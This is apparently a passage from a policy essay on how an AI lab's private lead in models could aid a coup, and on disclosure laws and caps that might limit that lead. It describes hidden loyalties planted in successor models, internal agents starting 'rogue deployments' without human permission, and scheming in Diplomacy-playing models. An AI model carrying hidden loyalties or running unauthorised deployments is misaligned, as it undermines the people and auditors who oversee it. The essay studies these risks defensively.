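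These results provide little evidence about exclusive access, because the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the public could use. They measure what a campaign with AI gains over a campaign without it. A plotter's lead would be the advantage of a private model over the best public one, and nobody has published a comparison of the two. If the advantage comes mostly from writing a lot quickly, a public model may already provide most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access, the companies that supply the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

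The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A short-lived effect could help a plot that depends on a vote next month, but a leader who needs public support for years would have to keep reaching the same people. The participants had also chosen to take part in a study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A general asked to betray the constitution might be much harder to persuade.

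*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI persuasion with campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be "a powerful alternative". A campaign could therefore replace some of its advertising with AI, but its opponent could use the same public models.

### Untested political advice

Strategic planning would be the most important AI capability for a gradual takeover. Forethought suggests that a good enough AI adviser could help a leader find legal loopholes, form useful alliances and dismantle checks on his power while keeping plausible deniability. Davidson expects AI to become good at this later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program works, but a political plan takes years to play out and can't be repeated under the same conditions. A laboratory could therefore have a large lead in mathematics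 or hacking but none in political advice.

We know of no test of AI advice in a domestic power struggle. The nearest is *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026), which gave six models 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked for the most likely official justification. An AI judge compared the answers with the real explanatory documents. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored about 4.6 out of 5, and the three open-weight Llama models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.00.

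The models did well on routine legislation, such as laws that implement EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual proposals. A plot to seize power would be very unusual, so its planners might get confident advice with little basis. More capable models also didn't reliably do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, scored as well overall as two versions of GPT-5. However, the task was to reproduce an official explanation, and a model that does this well could still be bad at predicting how a judge or a general would react.

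Other tests cover neighbouring skills:

- *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how models reason in simulated nuclear crises, which are conflicts between states.
- *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, and reports that scheming and betrayal emerge without special training.
- *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether the help depends on who asks, but not whether the help would work.

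Unlike the game Diplomacy, which has fixed rules, a coup is partly a fight over whose rules apply. Low scores on *PowerBench* would also be limited reassurance about insiders, because a company's leaders might be able to use a helpful-only version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Using a temporary lead to install loyal systems

Exclusive access lasts only until somebody else gets an equally good model. Davidson therefore thinks its most obvious use is to get loyal AI systems into the army and government, where they could keep serving the plotter after the lead was gone. A head of state could ask his AI adviser how to win the political argument for this openly. He might argue, for example, that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Once the robots were deployed, his opponents could not simply install their own AI on them.

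A chief executive who wanted AI models to be loyal to him would have to hide that loyalty. Forethought describes how he could order his AI workforce to build it into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to military systems. Auditors might miss it because their AI would be weaker than the AI that hid it.

If the company had only a short lead, the auditors would soon catch up. If it were four months ahead and the army took a year to test a new system, the auditors would finish the tests with better AI than the company had used to hide the loyalty. Davidson raises the similar problem that somebody could find the hidden loyalty five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. He also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems, and a company might not be able to control them all through one model. The plan becomes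 more dangerous if the auditors rely on AI from the same company, because their tools might share the hidden loyalty.

### The best model open to the opponents

The lead that matters for a coup is the one between the plotters' model and the best model open to the people who could stop them, such as judges, legislators, soldiers, journalists and dissenting staff. The lead over the general public is only a proxy for it. Suppose a company's leaders and staff start using a model four months before its public release, and no rival matches it in the meantime. The plotters' lead then depends on how each opponent gets its AI:

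| Opponent | When it gets the model | Plotters' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting staff who keep their access | Immediately | None |
| Journalists who use the public version | On release | 4 months |
| Soldiers whose supplier needs another 30 days | A month after release | 5 months |
| A court that approves new software once a year | Up to a year after release | Up to 16 months |

If a rival laboratory started selling an equally good model after six weeks, the journalists would be only six weeks behind, but the court might still wait for its annual review. Dissenting staff are the best-equipped opponents in this example, but their employer can switch off their access in a minute.

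If any one opponent could stop the plot alone, the group's smallest lead over any of them matters most. For example, if one staff member can expose the plan with evidence that everyone believes, it hardly matters how far behind the judges are. But if opponents depend on each other, the slowest may decide the outcome. A legislature might see through a false emergency decree within a day and still need a court to strike it down and the police to enforce the ruling.

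Plotters would have an advantage even if their opponents had equally capable models, because plotters choose the date and know what they are planning, while their opponents have to suspect something before they can ask an AI about it. But the opponents also have lawyers, officers and colleagues to help them, so the gap between the two sides may be smaller than the gap between their models suggests.

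### Two plots with the same lead

Suppose plotters have an AI that gives better strategic advice than anything their opponents can use, and the opponents get an equally good one four months later. The plotters might be officers who plan to seize the capital within six weeks, or a government that plans to weaken the courts, the electoral commission and the press over three years.

A four-month lead is about 17 weeks, so the officers could wait 11 weeks before starting and still finish in time. The same lead would cover only the first ninth of the government's plan. If only time mattered, as in the previous section's threshold condition, the lead would be long enough for the officers but not for the government.

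The officers' advantage might still be too small to matter. At the 2026 rate of progress, both sides would have broadly similar AI advisers. The advantage could be much larger if AI had recently automated its own development. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Forethought compares such a gap to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

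Even an excellent plan needs people to carry it out, and any of them might report it. If the officers need 20 accomplices and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the plot, it stays secret 36% of the time. With five accomplices, it stays secret 77% of the time. AI that could do the work of 15 accomplices might therefore help the officers more than better advice would.

The government is better off if it keeps getting new models early, because it then stays ahead for all three years, though never by more than four months. Suppose it uses AI to draft an unfair election law in January and a court hears the challenge in October. By then the challengers have better AI than the government had when it drafted the law. A continuing four-month lead is more useful for fast moves that are hard to reverse, such as replacing the electoral commission six weeks before a vote, and a three-year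 plan may include several of these.

### The debate after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 set off a debate in online forums about whether such a model made coups more likely. One argument was that a plot would now need fewer accomplices, because a few people could use the model to disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. On this view, Project Glasswing was a sensible response, but it left a private company to decide which organisations deserved protection.

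Others replied that keeping the model private was itself destabilising. They drew on Singh's theory and compared Mythos Preview to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup. While only one company had such a model, they argued, anyone who wanted to gain or keep power had a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company. They saw three possible outcomes: the government or a challenger could gain control of the model, the company could use it to seek power itself, or similar models could become widely available. An employee or partner might also find a valuable flaw and quietly sell it.

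Two of these endings have partly happened. The US government gained some control over who could use such models while they were still scarce, and according to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 ended much of the scarcity within months.

One sceptical argument is that skilled attackers already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive step. Singh's theory supports the second claim. Turning off a ministry's computers doesn't make the army obey the plotters, and a lead in hacking helps them little unless they can use it to change what soldiers expect to happen.

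The danger may be greater in countries that do not build the models. Participants in the debate suggested that the most exposed states would have weak institutions, a few critical computer systems and poor civilian control of the army. Their governments probably have no relationship with the leading laboratories, so they would be unlikely to get a restricted model in time to repair those systems. Plotters there could get ahead of the state's defenders with a model that anyone can download, if the defenders were slow to use it.

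## What developers must disclose, and proposals to limit the lead

To work out how long a developer's staff had a model before the public did, outsiders need the date internal use began and the release date, which is public. To judge how large the lead was, they also need a capability score for the private model. Laws in California, New York and the European Union address risks from models that developers use internally, but none clearly requires developers to publish the date internal use began or the score.

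### California and New York

California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require one.

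State officials learn more than the public does, but probably not enough to calculate the lag. They get a summary of risks without the underlying test results. If a model first appeared in the summary for January to March, officials would know only that staff had started using it at some point in those three months. Many delays last only weeks, so a three-month window is a large uncertainty. The law also calls for a review of risk assessments before a developer uses a model "extensively" internally, but does not define "extensively".

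New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats internal use nearly the same way. In the version that Kwon and Casper analysed in January 2026, developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. This gives officials a list of companies but not of their models.

Both laws could reveal a private model after an accident, because an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. Developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. These reports wouldn't reveal a model that causes no incident. California also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who knows that the company has had a much better model for six months may not qualify.

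Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules. The rules often don't make clear whether they cover internal use, they require checks at set times although the systems change constantly, and they give officials no independent way to learn which internal systems exist. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company decides that each change was too small to matter, it has nothing to report until the next quarterly summary.

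A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials could use this power only if they knew which company to ask, and the main penalty would apply only when a company releases a model without complying. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could use a very capable system internally for years before anybody noticed.

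### Whether EU law covers a purely internal model

The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it applies to a model that never leaves its developer, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as software and tools. It applies to companies that put a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". It also applies to organisations in the EU that use a system, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. An American developer could therefore come under the Act if engineers in its Paris office used an internal coding agent, or even if they only used research the agent had produced in California.

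The argument that the Act does not cover internal AI is stronger for models than for systems. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places "on the market", which in ordinary language excludes a model the company keeps private. Its definition of general-purpose models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

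Pistillo's main reply relies on the same recital, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can hardly use a model to write and run code without connecting it to tools, so most useful internal models would qualify. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would strangely cover weaker internal systems and exempt the most capable ones. A developer could still rely on the exemption for internal processes. The dispute might then depend on whether building the next commercial model is "essential" to providing it, and it would be odd to argue that it isn't.

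The EU AI Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim that this covers an AI system that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow, since the Act separately mentions "product-oriented" research and doesn't exempt it once a system is in service. He separates the two kinds of research by borrowing from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific, and the scaling-up of production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small deceptive model to study deception would be exempt, but using AI to get more out of the chips that train commercial models would not.

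He acknowledges that scale is an imperfect test, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still used for science. Purpose is no clearer, since a general discovery about learning may end up in a product a year later. Another provision excludes research and testing done before a system goes into service, so the training team's early experiments would probably fall outside the Act even on Pistillo's reading. The obligations would begin when staff started using the system for their work.

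How much European officials can learn about a lead depends on whether using a model internally in a system counts as placing it on the market. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must write a detailed report, with evaluation results, when they place a model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. If internal use does count, the detailed report would be due months before the public release, and officials could estimate the lag fairly well. The public still couldn't, unless somebody published the report's contents.

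### Disclosures that would reveal a lead

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. Most concern safety, but several would help to measure a lead or show who benefits from it:

| Disclosure | What it would show about the lead | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether internal models are relatives of public ones, for instance fine-tuned or distilled versions | Whether the private model is a new generation or a variant | Competitors could learn of a new pretraining run long before release |
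| Scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and long programming tasks | The capability gap in work that speeds up AI development | Little secrecy risk, but the tests are costly and the best models may soon reach the maximum |
| Share of the company's internal computing that runs these models | How heavily the company relies on them | Rivals could see its strategy and automate their own research faster |
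| How many employees have access, how senior they are and what restrictions apply | How exclusive the lead is | Details of the company's internal structure could leak |

To help measure the lead, the third figure would need to give the share for unreleased models alone. Charnock and colleagues count a public model as internally deployed if staff use it for important tasks, so a company could report a high share without having any private model.

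They also suggest asking developers how internal models differ from public ones in important fields such as hacking, and rank this question among their four highest priorities. Answering it may add little work, because Anthropic's safety policy already commits it to reporting on internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and OpenAI's policy covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.

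One proposal would have developers report sensitive answers confidentially. Regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details, while the public would get a general summary, and some facts could become public after a short delay. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. This would protect most trade secrets, but journalists, opposition politicians and smaller companies would depend on officials to tell them how large a lead was. That arrangement would work poorly if the government were using the model to gain an advantage over them.

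Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but decided it was a lower priority. Their reasons make sense for safety, since a model can be dangerous on its first day. But without that figure, an outsider with every answer in the table could estimate the capability gap but not tell whether the company had been ahead for two weeks or ten months.

Regulators also can't easily check such reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This is probably true of ordinary business decisions, but it is less convincing for an executive who wants to use a secret lead to gain power, since he may expect to control the people who would investigate him.

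METR, an outside evaluator, has already produced a rough measurement of the lead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. Pistillo quotes the report's finding that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public one. This is the most direct published estimate of the lead, but the average doesn't show how the lead varied between companies. All four could have been two months ahead, or three could have been level with the public frontier and the fourth eight months ahead.

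The process also made a long lead easier to hide than a short one. Any company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, and participants could remove private information from the report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though these would have been the most useful result for anyone worried that one company was getting far ahead of the others. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

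### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month added a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. All these promises are voluntary.

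The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they became partners in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, and Accenture clearly fails that test because of the joint business group.

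METR's arrangement is more independent. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had moved in, with desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove only material in categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

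People with this access could find out when staff first used a model by asking a colleague. METR already disclosed in its November report on Anthropic that three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, which gives a rough minimum for how long the company had them. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from that report, so outsiders may not get the figures they need even without a veto.

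Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, while METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic could presumably end.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for specific, time-limited projects. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI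 keeps its safety commitments.

The terms would also make it hard to publish how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, including capability scores. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that staff had used a model since August, Apollo might have to leave out the date, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

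Employees may be reluctant to mention such things at all. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals are likely to make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

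### Giving more people the same model

Disclosure lets opponents know that they are behind, but they need a comparable model to catch up. One proposal is to give legislatures, courts, opposition parties and public auditors access to new models at the same time as the executive.

Some of these bodies would gain more from quicker approval than from earlier access. A court that approves new software once a year can be 16 months behind a developer that waits four months to release its models. If the court got access to each model as soon as the developer had it, it could still be up to 12 months behind. If it approved new models within a month of their public release, it would be at most five months behind, and the developer would not have to share unreleased models.

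Each added user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. A parliament might have hundreds of members and thousands of staff, many easier targets for foreign spies than an AI company's engineers. The developer can limit the danger by keeping the weights on its own computers and giving these users a version with safeguards. They would then have equal help with law, strategy and public argument, but not with hacking. That is a sensible compromise for most users, though the people who defend electoral systems and military communications would need the less restricted version.

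It is easier to start by giving auditors access, because there are few of them and they need the model for a narrow purpose. They should also have tools from a different developer, in case one company's models share a hidden loyalty.

Having several independent suppliers would also keep a government or its opponents from depending on one company. The Pentagon lost little general capability when it broke with Anthropic because it could buy nearly equal models elsewhere. But a government can restrict several suppliers at once. In late June 2026, officials were holding back the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer with contracts at both would still have had weaker models than the approved users.

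Having more frontier developers also means there are more places from which somebody can steal a dangerous model. Kwon and Casper say good protection would include development systems cut off from the internet, tight limits on staff access and checks on every equipment supplier. These measures are expensive and slow down work, so a company in a close race has a reason to skip them. A country with five frontier developers might be safer from a domestic coup than a country with one, but more vulnerable to foreign theft.

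### A ceiling on internal-only use

A more direct way to shrink the lead is to limit how long a developer may use a model that nobody else has. Anthropic's staff first got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so a 30-day limit would have required the company to release it or stop using it by 26 March. That is 12 days before Anthropic announced the programme that let defenders use the model to repair their software. Releasing the model to the public by that deadline would have ended Anthropic's lead, but it would also have given attackers the model before Mozilla and others had finished their repairs.

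A developer could meet the limit by releasing a version with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The public would catch up in most kinds of work, and vetted defenders could keep their head start in hacking. But the safeguards could fail. UK testers made progress towards defeating those on Fable 5 in a brief trial, and a company working to a legal deadline would have less time to fix such problems.

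Keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios and the attack on Hugging Face showed. METR's report on the four companies concluded that internal agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made these deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected them to be able to within months. If a model is too dangerous to release, that is also a reason to restrict how its developer uses it, and the developer could satisfy the ceiling by no longer using the model.

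A limit on how many days a developer can use a model internally would be easy to evade if it applied to each model separately. The developer could retrain the model slightly every four weeks, rename it and restart the count. The limit would have to apply to a level of capability instead. For example, it could forbid more than 60 days of internal use of any model that scores more than three points above the best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The uncertainty in a new model's score can be larger than three points, so developers and regulators would often disagree about whether a model was over the threshold.

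Kwon and Casper mention a limit that is easier to measure, a cap on the total computing power a developer may use to run an internal system before it meets regulatory requirements. Under such a cap, staff could test a new model but couldn't have it do half a year's research. But the amount of computing power used is only loosely related to how dangerous the use is. A model might need very little to find a serious flaw in a widely used program, while harmless customer support work could use up the allowance.

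Patel proposes that a model should be public for at least 90 days before its developer uses it to build a successor, which is meant to limit the growth of the lead. Rivals could buy access to the same model for their own research, so no company could accelerate alone. Safety researchers inside the company would presumably keep access, since they aren't building the successor. But much of the work that makes a model safe also makes it more useful, so somebody would have to decide which work counted as safety research.

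OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for perplexity and other measurements, which none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The limits are meant for safety, but they could also shrink the lead of internal models over public ones. If the best internal model stopped improving at the limit and its developer released it four months later, the public would then have caught up. If the developer kept the model private, its lead would last until a rival or an open-weight developer reached the same level.

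Such a limit would leave large gaps, because a company could respect it and still get much further ahead through better post-training. Microsoft has tested one of its models on OpenAI's data, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* warns that scores may be hard to compare across laboratories, which train on different data and divide text differently. OpenAI published its pretraining metrics while accepting that they help competitors see where it stands, which suggests that fear of rivals need not prevent all disclosure.

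### Two figures for each model

Outsiders could observe the lag if developers published a date and a test score for every model that was better than anything on sale when their staff began using it. The date would be when employees outside the training team first got access to the model. The score would be on a shared scale, from tests run the same way as those for public models. Developers would have to include cancelled and withheld models, because a list of released ones would leave out the longest leads.

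Release dates and the scores of public models are already available, so outsiders could calculate the rest. Suppose a company reported the following, and no rival sold anything better than its Model A:

| Model | First wide internal use | ECI score | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 158 | 1 June |
| B | 1 May | 163 | None yet |

On 1 July the company would be five points ahead of the public. It would have had the public's current capability since 1 March, so the backward lag would be 122 days. Model A's release delay was 92 days, and Model B's would be at least 61. The forward lag would become known when somebody released a model that scored 163.

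A company worried about competitors could give the figures to a regulator immediately and publish them 90 days later, with the date rounded to the month. The public would learn about most leads only after they had ended, but could still see whether leads were growing. General scores would not reveal a model that was exceptional only at hacking, so the developer of such a model should also report a hacking score. An embedded evaluator could check the dates against the company's access records and repeat the tests. The developer already knows the dates and has usually run most of the tests on its strongest models.
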